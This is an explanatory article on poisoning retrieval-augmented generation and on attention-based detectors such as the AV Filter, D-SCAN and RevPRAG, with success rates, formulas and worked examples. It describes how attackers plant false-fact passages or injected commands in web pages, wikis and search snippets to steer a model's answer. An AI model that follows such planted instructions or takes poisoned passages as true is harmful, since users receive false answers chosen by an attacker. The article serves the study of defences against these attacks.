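# Attention-based detection of poisoned retrieval content, and why attacks struggle to be both effective and stealthy

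## What is retrieval poisoning, and when is it stealthy?

Retrieval poisoning is an attack on systems that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches passages relevant to a question and a language model answers from them. Search engines with AI summaries, chatbots that cite web pages and company assistants that consult internal documents all work this way. Without changing the model, the attacker plants text where the model will read it and give a false answer of the attacker's choosing. RAG gives a model access to facts newer than its training data, but it also lets anyone who can write a passage that the system fetches influence the answer. Some recent defences look for signs of planted passages in the model's attention weights, which are numbers the model computes as it processes text. Whether an attack can escape such a defence depends partly on how one defines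 stealth.

### One question, ten passages

One question in RealtimeQA, a collection of questions about current events, is how many of the six planned central towers of Barcelona's Sagrada Família are complete. A RAG system answers it in two steps. First, a retriever scores the passages in a corpus, such as web pages or short chunks of Wikipedia, for relevance to the question. It typically converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measures how close the lists are. The k highest-scoring passages, here ten, form the retrieved set. Second, the system pastes an instruction, the ten passages and the question into one input, and the model writes its answer. In this basic design, nothing marks one passage as more trustworthy than another.

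The correct answer in the dataset is five. In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) added a passage that gives the number as three, and Llama 2, an open model from Meta, answered three. The added text is the poisoned passage, and "three" is the target answer.

### Who can plant the text

Almost anyone can plant poisoned text on much of the web. The possible attackers listed in *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) are people who edit Wikipedia, people who publish fake news or host a website, and insiders who can write to a company's private documents. In a harmless case, the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain put a false article about the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists on his own little-visited website to see whether AI tools would repeat it. According to Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating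 glory*, they did.

Research agents run many web searches and then write a report with citations. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) put 176 questions to three open-source research agents. Of the addresses the agents retrieved, 17–23% led to user-generated pages, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia entries, which strangers can edit.

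Moderation limits this, though unevenly. Wikipedia's editors often revert vandalism within minutes, as Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) note in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. But many corpora come from periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, and a snapshot taken before the revert keeps the bad edit. Zhang and colleagues also describe a single editor whose hundreds of fake articles on Russian history went undiscovered on Chinese Wikipedia for more than a decade.

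The best measurement of how public posts reach AI answers comes from Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. Of 22 publishing platforms tied to sources that AI search engines cite, 15 had low or medium barriers to opening an account and posting. The researchers then posted about a concept they had made up, and eight of ten AI search services cited the posts within seven days. This was an easy case, because a made-up concept has no genuine pages to compete with. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, notes that the posts on other topics mostly were not cited. Liu and colleagues say they do not claim a reliable way to steer arbitrary answers.

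### Getting retrieved and changing the answer

To succeed, a poisoned passage must be retrieved, and it must then lead the model to give the attacker's target answer. Zou and colleagues call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. The two can conflict. For example, a passage that merely repeated the question would rank very high but would not change the model's answer.

If the model never gives the target answer without the poison, the overall chance of success is a product:

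Pr(target answer) = Pr(retrieved) × Pr(target answer, given retrieved)

The research-agent experiments show both factors. Zhang and colleagues added about 13 words promoting an invented product or service to the search snippet of one popular page. They altered the search results before the agent received them and did not change the live web. With STORM, one of the three agents, the altered snippet reached the agent in 76.2% of runs, and the report named the promoted item in 48.6% of those, or about 37% of all runs.

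Studies of detection usually skip the first factor. Choudhary and colleagues insert the poisoned passage directly into a set of genuine search results, so their experiments assume it has already been retrieved. This is a reasonable way to isolate the second factor, but the resulting success rate overstates how often an attacker would succeed if they also had to get the passage retrieved.

Poisoned passages come in two kinds. The first, which Choudhary and colleagues call content-poisoning, states false facts and leaves the model to draw the false conclusion. PoisonedRAG is the standard example. Its attacker cannot read the corpus or query the language model, and in the simpler version cannot query the retriever either. With five planted passages per question in a corpus of about 2.7 million, it produced the target answer on 97% of attacked questions from Natural Questions, a widely used question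 set. The second kind, instruction-poisoning, contains a command addressed to the model. It is prompt injection, which Greshake and colleagues described in 2023, delivered through retrieved passages. It relies on the model following instructions, while PoisonedRAG relies on the model treating retrieved text as true.

### How much poison, and how to score it

The 97% figure should be read alongside the corruption fraction, ε, which is the share of the retrieved set that is poisoned. Zou and colleagues planted five passages per question and, by default, retrieved five, so poisoned passages could fill the whole set. On Natural Questions, they made up about 96% of it. When Zou and colleagues retrieved more than five passages, the set also included genuine ones, and the success rate fell.

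Choudhary and colleagues set ε at 0.1, meaning one poisoned passage in ten. PoisonedRAG's passages then succeeded against undefended systems on between 5% and 30% of questions, depending on which of five models and three question sets were used. The difference in ε is the most likely reason for the gap between the two studies, but it may not explain all of it because they also differ in corpus and models. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) goes further, claiming that PoisonedRAG works only when poisoned texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer. This seems too strong given that the attack sometimes succeeds with one poisoned passage in ten, unless hardly any of the other nine contained the answer.

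Three percentages describe how an attack or a defence performs:

- Attack success rate (ASR): attacked questions on which the system gives the target answer.
- Clean accuracy: correct answers when nobody is attacking.
- Robust accuracy: correct answers under attack.

All three measures are needed. A defence that made the system refuse every question would bring the ASR to zero but be useless. Robust accuracy and ASR also need not add up to 100%, since a model can give an answer that is neither correct nor the attacker's target, or give no answer. In one of the worst cases that Choudhary and colleagues report, Llama 2 answered 61% of RealtimeQA questions correctly with clean passages. With one prompt-injection passage among the ten, it answered 5.8% correctly, gave the target answer on 88.2%, and did neither on the remaining 6%.

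### Attention weights

A language model of the usual design, the transformer, reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce the next token it has to draw on the earlier ones, and it decides how much to draw on each by computing an attention weight. Roughly, the model gives every earlier token j a match score s for the token i that it is now working on, and converts the scores into shares:

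weight(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) ÷ the sum of exp(s(i, m)) over all available tokens m

Attention weights are positive and sum to one, so when one token's weight rises, the total weight on the others falls. A transformer has many layers, each with parallel units called heads, and every head computes its own weights. Getting a single number for a passage therefore requires combining weights across heads and layers.

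In the Sagrada Família example, a few tokens in the poisoned passage, including the number 3, received more of Llama 2's attention than many of the genuine passages did in total. Choudhary and colleagues use attention as a proxy for influence and say explicitly that they do not claim it measures causation.

Seeing these numbers requires white-box access, which means access to a model's weights and internal signals. Black-box access means seeing only inputs and outputs. The terms are ambiguous in this literature because a RAG system contains more than one model, and the access may belong to the attacker or the defender. Zou and colleagues call an attack white-box when the attacker can inspect the retriever, though the attacker can never inspect the language model. Choudhary and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the entire system and corpus, but their detector depends on the defender's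 white-box access. For a closed model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, where the defender lacks that access, they run the same text through an open model, Mistral-7B, and use its attention instead.

### Hidden from whom?

Calling an attack stealthy says little until one names the observer. There are at least three.

The first is a human reader, such as a forum moderator or a user who clicks on a citation. A passage that commands the model to give a certain answer looks odd to anyone, but a fluent paragraph with one wrong number looks normal, at least to a reader who doesn't know the right number. How well such text survives real moderation is an open question, and Zhang and colleagues say they did not test it.

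The second observer is a filter that examines only the text. It usually computes perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, and discards passages that score too high. This catches garbled strings produced by an optimisation program but works poorly against well-written poison. Zhang and colleagues compared 300 poisoned snippets with 300 ordinary ones of the same length and found the poisoned ones slightly more fluent, so a perplexity filter would discard genuine forum posts and keep the poison. The best of their three fluency measures scored only 0.675 at separating the two groups, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

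Choudhary and colleagues tested a filter that removes the passage with the highest perplexity, using three models and three question sets. It cut the attack success rate (ASR) of prompt injection by more than 40% in all nine combinations, and in one from 73.2% to 6.4%. But the ASR of PoisonedRAG's passages rose slightly in eight of the nine, most likely because the filter removed genuine passages and left the false one with less competition.

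The third observer is a detector that reads the model's internal signals while the model answers. It may use attention weights, as the AV Filter of Choudhary and colleagues does, or activations, the intermediate values that pass between a model's layers, as in *RevPRAG* (2024). A moderator or a perplexity filter assesses each passage by itself, but the internal signals also depend on the question, the nine other passages and the answer. This detector can therefore catch a well-written passage that gets past both a careful reader and a perplexity filter, because that passage may be the only one of the ten that supports the model's answer. Zou and colleagues rate prompt injection as less stealthy than their own attack, which is fair for observers who look at the text, but Choudhary and colleagues find that the two attacks leave comparable traces inside the model.

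### The distinguishability game

Choudhary and colleagues quantify stealth by adapting a method from cryptography, where secrecy is defined by whether an opponent can tell two things apart. Their Stealth Attack Distinguishability Game has an arbiter, an attacker and a defender.

1. The arbiter picks a question and a target answer, and retrieves a clean set of k passages.
2. The attacker, who knows the system and the corpus, supplies poisoned passages, at most ε × k of them, rounded down. The arbiter adds them to the corpus and retrieves again.
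3. The arbiter flips a coin to decide the order and hands the defender the question and both sets.
4. The defender, who has no access to the corpus, must pick the poisoned set.

The defender's advantage is the distance of its win rate from one half:

Adv = | Pr(defender wins) − ½ |

Random guessing gives an advantage of 0, and perfect detection gives ½. The definition uses an absolute value because a defender who is wrong 80% of the time could be right 80% of the time by reversing every guess. An attack is τ-stealthy if no efficient defender has an advantage greater than τ, where "efficient" means that the defender's computing time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. A perfectly stealthy attack has τ = 0.

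Because that definition requires that no detector succeed, one successful detector is enough to refute a claim of stealth, but one failure doesn't show that other detectors would fail too. Choudhary and colleagues built a defender that picks as poisoned whichever set of passages has the model's attention spread more unevenly over it. It chose correctly 78% of the time on average, an advantage of 0.28, with results from 41% to 99% depending on the model, the questions, the attack and the detector's settings. They counted only attacks that had changed the answer of an undefended system. This suits their argument, which concerns attacks that work, but the game as they define it also counts failed attacks.

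The game is also easier than detecting poisoning in a deployed system. With ten passages and a budget of one poisoned passage, the game's two sets share at least nine passages, so the defender can compare them and look at what differs. A deployed defender has only one retrieved set and must decide whether its attention pattern is unusual without a clean version for comparison. Attention can be uneven in clean sets too, perhaps because one passage answers the question far better than the rest. When Choudhary and colleagues ran the AV Filter on clean sets alone, it wrongly removed something from 24% of them on average, and from as many as 36% in the worst settings. If one question in a thousand were under attack, a 24% rate would mean about 240 false alarms for every poisoned set. The game doesn't measure how often a defender raises false alarms on clean sets alone, because one of its two sets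 is always poisoned.

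## How does a defence find poison in attention weights, and how well does it do?

The Attention-Variance Filter (AV Filter) of Choudhary and colleagues measures each passage's share of the answer's attention and removes the passage with the largest share if the shares are too uneven. Against attacks not designed to evade the filter, it cut the average attack success rate (ASR) from about 26% to about 7%. Because it is also triggered by many clean sets, it is better at cleaning up a retrieved set than at detecting an attack.

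### A score for each passage

The filter uses the Normalized Passage Attention Score (NPAS), which is the percentage of the answer's attention to all retrieved passages that goes to one passage. Computing it takes three steps.

The first step averages the attention weights over heads and layers. The smallest version of Llama 2 has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so it computes 1,024 weights for every pair of tokens. Averaging them gives a single table, A, whose entry A(i, j) is the mean attention from token i of the answer to token j of the input. This average is steadier than any one head, and the defender doesn't have to work out in advance which heads matter. But if only a few heads carry a strong signal, the others dilute it.

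The second step adds up the attention that each passage z receives, counting only its α most attended tokens:

Score(z) = the sum of A(i, j) over all answer tokens i and the α most attended tokens j in z

The third step turns the scores into percentages:

NPAS(z) = 100 × Score(z) ÷ the sum of the scores of all k passages

With ten passages, the mean NPAS is 10% for every question and model. Raw scores vary much more, partly because longer answers have more tokens to sum over. Normalising removes the effect of answer length, so a defence can use one threshold for every question.

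The limit α keeps a passage from scoring higher just because it is longer. Suppose two ordinary passages have 200 and 100 tokens, and every token receives a weight of 0.001. If all tokens count, the passages score 0.2 and 0.1. If only the five highest-weighted tokens count, both score 0.005.

A small α still captures most of the signal because the signal is concentrated in a few tokens. Choudhary and colleagues compared the most attended tokens in poisoned and genuine passages, using two models and three question sets. On average, the top token in a poisoned passage received 2.6 to 6 times as much weight as the top token in a genuine one. The most attended tokens in poisoned passages tend to be the words of the target answer, like the "3" in the Sagrada Família passage. Ideally, α would equal the number of these tokens, but that number depends on the length of the target answer, which the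 defender doesn't know. Choudhary and colleagues therefore tried α = 5, α = 10 and no limit.

Counting only the top five tokens reduces the effect of passage length but doesn't eliminate it. A longer passage has more tokens that could rank in the top five, and a passage that states the false answer twice has two copies of the words that attract attention.

Models also give slightly more attention to text near the end of the input, close to where the answer begins, so a genuine passage can look more influential in tenth place than in third. To reduce this effect, the filter reorders the passages by attention before computing the scores it acts on.

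### The filter loop

The AV Filter takes the retrieved set, a variance threshold δ and an assumed corruption fraction ε. It then works as follows.

1. Sort the passages by attention.
2. Run the model on the sorted passages and compute each one's NPAS.
3. Compute the variance of the scores, which is their average squared distance from the mean. If it is no higher than δ, stop.
4. Otherwise, remove the passage with the highest NPAS.
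5. Go back to step 2, unless the filter has already removed a fraction ε of the original set.

The model then answers from whatever passages remain.

Choudhary and colleagues computed the variance for clean RealtimeQA sets with Llama 2, counting all tokens, and set δ at the mean plus one standard deviation, which was 26.2. They used the same threshold for every other model, question set and value of α.

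A worked example shows what 26.2 means. (The arithmetic is an illustration and does not come from Choudhary and colleagues.) Say one passage in ten has an NPAS of 40% and the other nine share the remaining 60% equally, at about 6.67% each. The first is 30 points above the mean of 10%, and each of the others is 3.33 points below it, so

variance = (30² + 9 × 3.33²) ÷ 10 = 100

This is well over the threshold, so the filter removes the first passage. More generally, if one passage has a score of x% and the other nine are equal, the variance is (x − 10)² ÷ 9, which reaches the threshold of 26.2 when x is about 25.4%. One passage can therefore receive about two and a half times its equal share before the filter acts. Differences among the other nine only add to the variance, so any passage above 25.4% triggers a removal. In practice, a somewhat lower score is often enough.

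The cap on removals matters as much as the threshold. With ten passages and ε = 0.1, the loop ends after one removal, however uneven the remaining scores are. If a genuine passage has the highest score, the filter discards it and leaves the poison with one fewer genuine passage to compete against. *InceptionRAG* (2026), a later attack paper that tests the filter among other defences, describes a loop that continues until the variance falls below the threshold. That version could still remove the poison after discarding a genuine passage, but it could also remove several genuine passages. A defender using the capped version has to guess how many poisoned passages to allow for.

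### Results against attacks that ignore the filter

Choudhary and colleagues used 100 questions from each of four sets: RealtimeQA, a multiple-choice version of it, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. HotpotQA questions are multi-hop, meaning they need facts from more than one passage. The passages came from Google Search or Wikipedia, and one in ten was poisoned unless otherwise stated. The five models were Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral-7B, GPT-4o and a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The newest dates from January 2025, so the results may not carry over to current models.

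In the distinguishability game, the defender's average win rate of 78% hid large differences between question sets. The defender won about 84% of the time on both versions of RealtimeQA but only about 68% on Natural Questions. In three combinations it did worse than a coin flip:

- 41% with Llama 3.1 on Natural Questions, against PoisonedRAG's passages with α = 5
- 47% with the DeepSeek model on multiple-choice RealtimeQA, also against PoisonedRAG's passages with α = 5
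- 48% with Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, against prompt injection with all tokens counted

Natural Questions is probably harder because attention is often uneven there even without an attack. The filter removed a passage from 36% of clean Natural Questions sets with both models tested, compared with about 10% of clean multiple-choice sets.

The filter has to identify the poisoned passage as well as detect that something is wrong. Choudhary and colleagues tested this with Mistral-7B and Llama 2, counting only attacks that had worked on an undefended system. The filter removed the poisoned passage in 86% of these cases. The rate was about 94% for prompt injection and about 78% for PoisonedRAG's false facts. It was lowest, at 47%, with Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions.

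The table gives the ASR, in percent, for some of the best and worst results. HotpotQA used Wikipedia passages and the other sets used search results.

| Model and questions | Attack | No defence | α = 5 | α = 10 | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, RealtimeQA | Prompt injection | 88.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1, RealtimeQA | PoisonedRAG | 29.4 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o, Natural Questions | Prompt injection | 33.0 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 11.4 |
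| Llama 2, Natural Questions | PoisonedRAG | 5.8 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, RealtimeQA | PoisonedRAG | 17.0 | 20.3 | 14.6 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Natural Questions | Prompt injection | 33.0 | 29.3 | 24.0 | 19.3 |
| Llama 2, HotpotQA | PoisonedRAG | 65.6 | 17.0 | 17.0 | 28.6 |
| Llama 2, HotpotQA | Prompt injection | 90.2 | 11.4 | 10.4 | 44.0 |

Choudhary and colleagues ran 30 combinations of model, question set and attack with search results. The ASR averages 26.4% without a defence. With the filter, it averages 8.3% at α = 5, 7.1% at α = 10 and 7.0% with all tokens. The averages in their paper are a little lower, between 4.8% and 6.6% depending on the question set. Those figures match the averages from using the best α for each combination, which a defender can't choose without knowing the attack. The difference is small, though, and the filter stops most of these attacks at any of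 the three settings.

Accuracy recovers less than the ASR suggests. Across the same combinations, the models answered about 62% of questions correctly with clean passages and 42% under attack. The filter, with all tokens counted, raised accuracy under attack to 55%, recovering about three-fifths of the loss.

The defence fails most clearly on the DeepSeek model. On Natural Questions, prompt injection still succeeded on 19% to 29% of questions, and on RealtimeQA with α = 5, PoisonedRAG's passages succeeded slightly more often with the filter than without it. This may be because the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, though nobody has tested this. NPAS sums attention over everything the model writes, so attention from a long stretch of reasoning could outweigh attention from the few tokens that state the answer.

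A filter can also lower accuracy when the attack is weak. PoisonedRAG's passages succeeded against undefended Llama 2 on only 5.8% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset, and the model answered 56.8% correctly. With the filter, accuracy under attack fell to 50–52%, because the filter had few successful attacks to prevent but still discarded useful passages.

The filter had mixed results against other content-poisoning attacks. CorruptRAG, the attack proposed in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, succeeded against undefended Llama 2 on 63.4% of RealtimeQA questions. The filter cut this to 15.4% with α = 5, but only to 38.8% with all tokens. The filter also does worse when more passages are poisoned. When four of ten passages were poisoned and the filter was allowed to remove four, PoisonedRAG still had an average attack success rate of about 33%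 on multiple-choice questions.

Choudhary and colleagues also tested a cruder method that doesn't use attention weights. It relies on a reranker, a model that scores passages for relevance to the question. A system normally keeps the passages a reranker rates highest, but this method deletes the top one, on the theory that a poisoned passage offers an unusually direct answer. Against prompt injection, it often beat the AV Filter, which had the lowest ASR in at most one of nine combinations. The injected passages in these tests repeat the question word for word, so a reranker finds them easily. The AV Filter did better against false facts, with the lowest ASR in six of nine combinations for PoisonedRAG and in all nine for RAG Paradox, another attack that plants false claims. A drawback of the reranker method is that it removes the most relevant passage from every clean set.

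Isolation defences, which answer from each passage separately, can push the ASR lower still, though often with lower accuracy under attack.

### How much of the signal is length?

To make PoisonedRAG's attack stronger, Choudhary and colleagues repeated its text twice within each poisoned passage. These passages average 369 to 391 characters, about twice the length of the genuine search results. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026), a survey of how 21 studies built the poison they tested against, lists this repetition as a cue that might help a detector for reasons unrelated to poisoning.

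Choudhary and colleagues conclude that length doesn't explain their results. This is reasonable for prompt injection, where the injected passages are barely longer than genuine ones, if at all. The conclusion is weaker for PoisonedRAG, whose passages are longer. If length helps the detector, counting all tokens instead of the top five should make PoisonedRAG passages easier to spot and prompt injection no easier. The win rates in the distinguishability game mostly fit this pattern. Counting all tokens raised the win rate against PoisonedRAG in 10 of 12 combinations of model and question set, and lowered it against prompt injection in 9 of 12.

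Length can't be the whole explanation, because the filter also works well against PoisonedRAG with α = 5. With Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, for example, it cut the ASR from 23.4% to 7.4%. But the results with all tokens probably overstate how well the filter works when the poison is long.

The reverse problem may explain the poor HotpotQA result. Passages from HotpotQA's Wikipedia corpus had a median length of 79 words in the sample Kumar and Sahaym measured. A single injected command is much shorter, so when the score includes every token, genuine passages can have a large attention total just because they are longer. That would fit Llama 2's ASR of 44.0% with all tokens, against 11.4% with the top five.

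However, α = 5 lowered clean accuracy on Wikipedia passages. Mistral-7B's fell from 59% to 43% on Natural Questions and from 51% to 40% on HotpotQA, while Llama 2's fell by 12 and 9 points, respectively. Counting all tokens did not reduce either model's clean accuracy, possibly because clean sets rarely had enough variance to trigger the filter. For Llama 2 on Wikipedia, therefore, no setting both protected the answers and preserved clean accuracy.

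### Attention from a second model

The defender can't see GPT-4o's attention weights, so Choudhary and colleagues use those of a second model, Mistral-7B, to choose which retrieved text to remove. GPT-4o then answers from the rest.

The method depends on the passage that misleads GPT-4o also drawing Mistral's attention, though the two models don't have to give identical answers. This was usually true for these attacks. On RealtimeQA, the filter cut the ASR of prompt injection against GPT-4o from 33.4% to between 4.8% and 7.0%, and that of PoisonedRAG from 26.6% to between 9.2% and 11.0%.

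GPT-4o lost between 6 and 7 points of accuracy on clean search results, compared with an average of about 3 for the open models. Mistral-7B also lost about 6 points when it filtered passages for itself, which suggests that the loss comes from Mistral's attention and that a better auxiliary model might reduce it. Choudhary and colleagues tried only one pairing, so it is unclear how far the two models can differ before the method stops working. The obvious test would be a passage written to mislead only the closed model.

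### A filter is not an alarm

Whether a 24% false positive rate is tolerable depends on what the system does after a detection. A filter that makes a mistake removes one genuine passage out of ten, and the other nine usually still contain the answer. In the tests with search results, clean accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 percentage points on average, and the largest drop was 8.4 points.

This tolerance depends on Choudhary and colleagues' assumption that at least two genuine passages support the correct answer. If only one does, it may attract most of the attention because it is useful, and the filter will then remove it.

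An alarm is different, since each one costs somebody time, or blocks an answer. Take again the case of one poisoned set in 1,000, with its 240 or so false alarms. (The rate is an assumption, as nobody has measured the real one.) The filter would catch the poisoned set with a probability of about 0.86, so the share of alarms that are real would be

0.86 ÷ (0.86 + 240) ≈ 0.0036

or about one in 280. An analyst who investigated every removal would find almost nothing but ordinary passages.

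Raising the threshold helps only a little. At δ = 40 instead of 26.2, the false positive rate still averaged 17%. Even if the filter caught just as much poison at the higher threshold, about one alarm in 200 would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be below 0.1%.

The threshold also produces more false positives than a bell curve would predict. It flagged 24% of clean sets with the same model and question set that supplied it, whereas only about 16% of values on a bell curve lie above the mean plus one standard deviation. The distribution of variances may have a long upper tail, or sorting the passages may raise the variance. A defender would need to measure the rate on their own questions, because it ranged from 9% to 36% across the six combinations tested.

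### D-SCAN: a trained detector

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, use a similar signal to classify a whole retrieved set as clean or poisoned. They first tested whether a model becomes less confident when it is misled. On a set of multi-hop questions, Llama 3.1 was more confident when the passages were poisoned. It assigned higher probabilities to the words of its answers, and ten answers sampled for the same question agreed more closely. A detector that relies on low confidence would therefore miss these attacks.

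Attention was more informative. Their detector, D-SCAN, computes an attention density for each passage, which is the total attention the passage receives from the answer divided by its number of tokens. This is another way to handle length. While the AV Filter counts a fixed number of tokens, D-SCAN takes an average over all of them. It then converts the densities into shares w that sum to one, and computes their entropy:

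H = − the sum of w × ln(w) over all passages

Entropy is highest when every passage has an equal share of attention, and it falls as attention concentrates. For five passages with equal shares, it is ln(5), or about 1.61. If two passages had 40% each and the other three split the rest equally, it would be about 1.27. Ren and colleagues found that entropy was lower on average in poisoned sets, a pattern they call attention collapse.

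D-SCAN measures entropy, variance and density over both passages and individual tokens, then feeds them into a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of these features. The classifier learns its weights from examples of clean and poisoned sets. The AV Filter needs only clean sets to choose its threshold, whereas a defender using D-SCAN also needs poisoned examples that resemble future attacks.

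In their tests, Ren and colleagues retrieved five Wikipedia passages per question and replaced two with passages generated by PoisonedRAG's method, so the corruption fraction was 0.4, four times the usual figure in the AV Filter tests. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned set gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

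| Detector | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-SCAN, ten sampled answers | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| D-SCAN, one answer | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B as a zero-shot detector | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| RevPRAG | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

D-SCAN's best scores require the model to answer each question ten times. An ordinary deployment generates only one answer, and in that setting D-SCAN does only slightly better than Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model not trained for the task. Other general models did much worse, and two larger Qwen models did worse than the 7B one, so a defender couldn't count on choosing a general model that detects poison well.

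Ren and colleagues attribute most of D-SCAN's success to its passage-level features, which compare passages with one another. Their ablation, which removes one group of features at a time, only partly supports this. Removing the passage-level features hurt performance more on 2WikiMultihopQA, but removing the token-level features hurt more on HotpotQA, and the two had nearly equal effects on MuSiQue.

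D-SCAN also detected poisoned sets when the attack failed to change the answer, though less well than when it succeeded. This is useful because detecting a failed attack can alert defenders before a later one succeeds. It also means that uneven attention alone doesn't show that a passage changed the answer.

A more serious weakness of the test set is that, according to Kumar and Sahaym, the poisoned passages contain 119 to 162 words, while the genuine ones all have exactly 100. Counting words alone separates the two groups with an AUC of 0.999, better than D-SCAN. D-SCAN evidently doesn't make full use of this difference, or it would score higher, and dividing attention by length should remove some of its effect. But the token-level features could still reflect length. Repeating the test with passages of equal length would check this.

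Ren and colleagues also don't report a false positive rate at a threshold that a defender would use. AUC measures how well a detector ranks sets, but a deployed system has to pick a threshold, and a high AUC doesn't guarantee good performance there. Kumar and Sahaym tested their own detector, which uses text instead of attention, on a medical test set after changing the length of the poisoned passages. Its AUC was still 0.953, but at its existing threshold it missed 98.6% of the poison. Of the 21 studies they surveyed, 12 gave no false positive rate for the threshold in use. Choudhary and colleagues did give one, so the base-rate calculation is possible for the AV Filter but not for D-SCAN.

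### RevPRAG: activations instead of attention

*RevPRAG* records the activations (the values passed between layers) at the last token of the input, because by then the model has processed the question and all the passages. A small neural network learns to place activations that lead to correct answers close together, and those that lead to poisoned answers somewhere else. The detector then gives a new answer the same label as the nearest of about 100 labelled examples.

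In its own tests, RevPRAG detected between 96% and 99.9% of poisoned answers, with a false positive rate usually between 0.1% and 7%. Its performance hardly changed when only one of the five retrieved passages was poisoned. At its headline rates of 98% detection and 1% false positives, and again assuming that one set in 1,000 is poisoned, about one alarm in 11 would be real, compared with one in 280 for the AV Filter.

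The comparison by Ren and colleagues is much less favourable, with an AUC between 0.71 and 0.75. Part of the gap may come from the choice of examples. RevPRAG uses only correct answers from accurate passages and target answers from poisoned ones, while D-SCAN's tests include cases in which the model received poisoned passages but didn't give the target answer. The questions and some of the models also differ, and researchers don't always get the best results from a rival's method. An independent test of both detectors on the same data would be more informative than either set of figures.

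Like the other two methods, RevPRAG needs access to a model's internal signals, and like D-SCAN it needs poisoned examples for training. *RevPRAG* acknowledges that publishing its code may invite adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Neither *RevPRAG* nor *When Context Bites* reports a test against such an attack. Choudhary and colleagues tested the AV Filter against adaptive attacks, and some got through.

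## Does attention show which passage moved the answer?

Attention often shows which passage moved the answer, at least for the attacks researchers have tested. When an attack succeeded, the AV Filter removed the poisoned passage 86% of the time. But it also removed a passage from 24% of clean sets, so heavy attention must have other causes too. The attention a passage receives can differ from the information it contributes, and both can differ from its causal effect, which is measured by removing the passage and checking whether the answer changes.

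### Attention, contribution and effect

For an answer y and a retrieved set R, the effect of a passage z is

Effect(z) = log Pr(y | R) − log Pr(y | R without z)

A large positive value means the model would have been much less likely to give the answer without the passage. A value near zero means it would probably have given the same answer anyway. Choudhary and colleagues say the ideal score would be a related quantity, the probability of getting the answer when the passage is in the set. They use attention instead because the model already computes it while answering, whereas a removal test takes an extra run for every passage.

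A passage's contribution depends on more than its attention weights. Every token also has a value vector, a list of numbers holding the content that a head can copy from it. The head's output is a weighted sum:

output = the sum of weight(j) × v(j) over all available tokens j

A token with a high weight and a small value vector therefore adds little. The table shows an invented case with one head and two tokens.

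| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Value vector | (0.1, 0) | (0, 5) |
| Size of contribution (weight × value) | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| Change in output if removed | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Token A gets nine times as much attention as token B but contributes less than a fifth as much to the output. Yet removing A changes the output far more than removing B does, because attention weights must sum to one. Without A, the weight on B rises from 0.1 to 1, and the output changes from (0.09, 0.5) to (0, 5). In a real input with thousands of tokens, removing one rarely frees up so much attention, but attention weight, contribution and the effect of removal can still rank passages differently.

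### Where the differences come from

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) found in *AttnTrace* that attention within a passage tends to concentrate on a few tokens, such as full stops. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. On the usual account, a head attends to them when it has nothing useful to read, and their small value vectors keep that attention from affecting the output. Wang and colleagues suspect instead that a full stop collects the meaning of the sentence before it, in which case attention to it would be informative. Either explanation could be true of a given token, and the attention weight alone doesn't show which.

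The best-known attention sink is the first token of the input. It lies outside the passages, so it doesn't affect NPAS, but sinks inside a passage do affect it. Even in the Sagrada Família example, the most attended tokens in the poisoned passage included "of" as well as "3" and "6".

Averaging over heads hides differences between them. In *Eyes-on-Me*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how closely each head's attention to a planted command tracked the probability that the model would obey it. The correlation ranged from −0.52 to 0.95 across eight heads in one layer of Google's Gemma 2B, so for some heads, more attention to the command went with a lower probability of obeying it.

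Averaging attention across heads can hide a large change in a few of them. As a rough example, suppose a tenth of the heads raise their attention to one passage from 10% to 40% of the total for all ten passages, while the other heads don't change. The passage's average share rises only to 13%. If the other nine passages have equal shares, the variance is (13 − 10)² ÷ 9 = 1, far below the AV Filter's threshold of 26.2.

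Information from a passage can also reach the answer indirectly. Unless a defence blocks it, tokens in later passages can attend to earlier passages, and the question, which comes after the passages, can attend to them all. By the time the model starts to answer, the vectors of the question's tokens may contain some of the poisoned passage's content. NPAS misses that route because it counts only attention from the answer to the passages. If the content has moved into another passage's tokens, NPAS attributes its influence to the wrong passage. Choudhary and colleagues mention attention rollout, which follows attention through successive layers, but prefer simple averages because they are stable and easy to deploy.

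A passage's position also affects how much attention it gets, which is why the AV Filter reorders the passages. But their order can affect the model's answer, so reordering may change the answer before the filter removes anything.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

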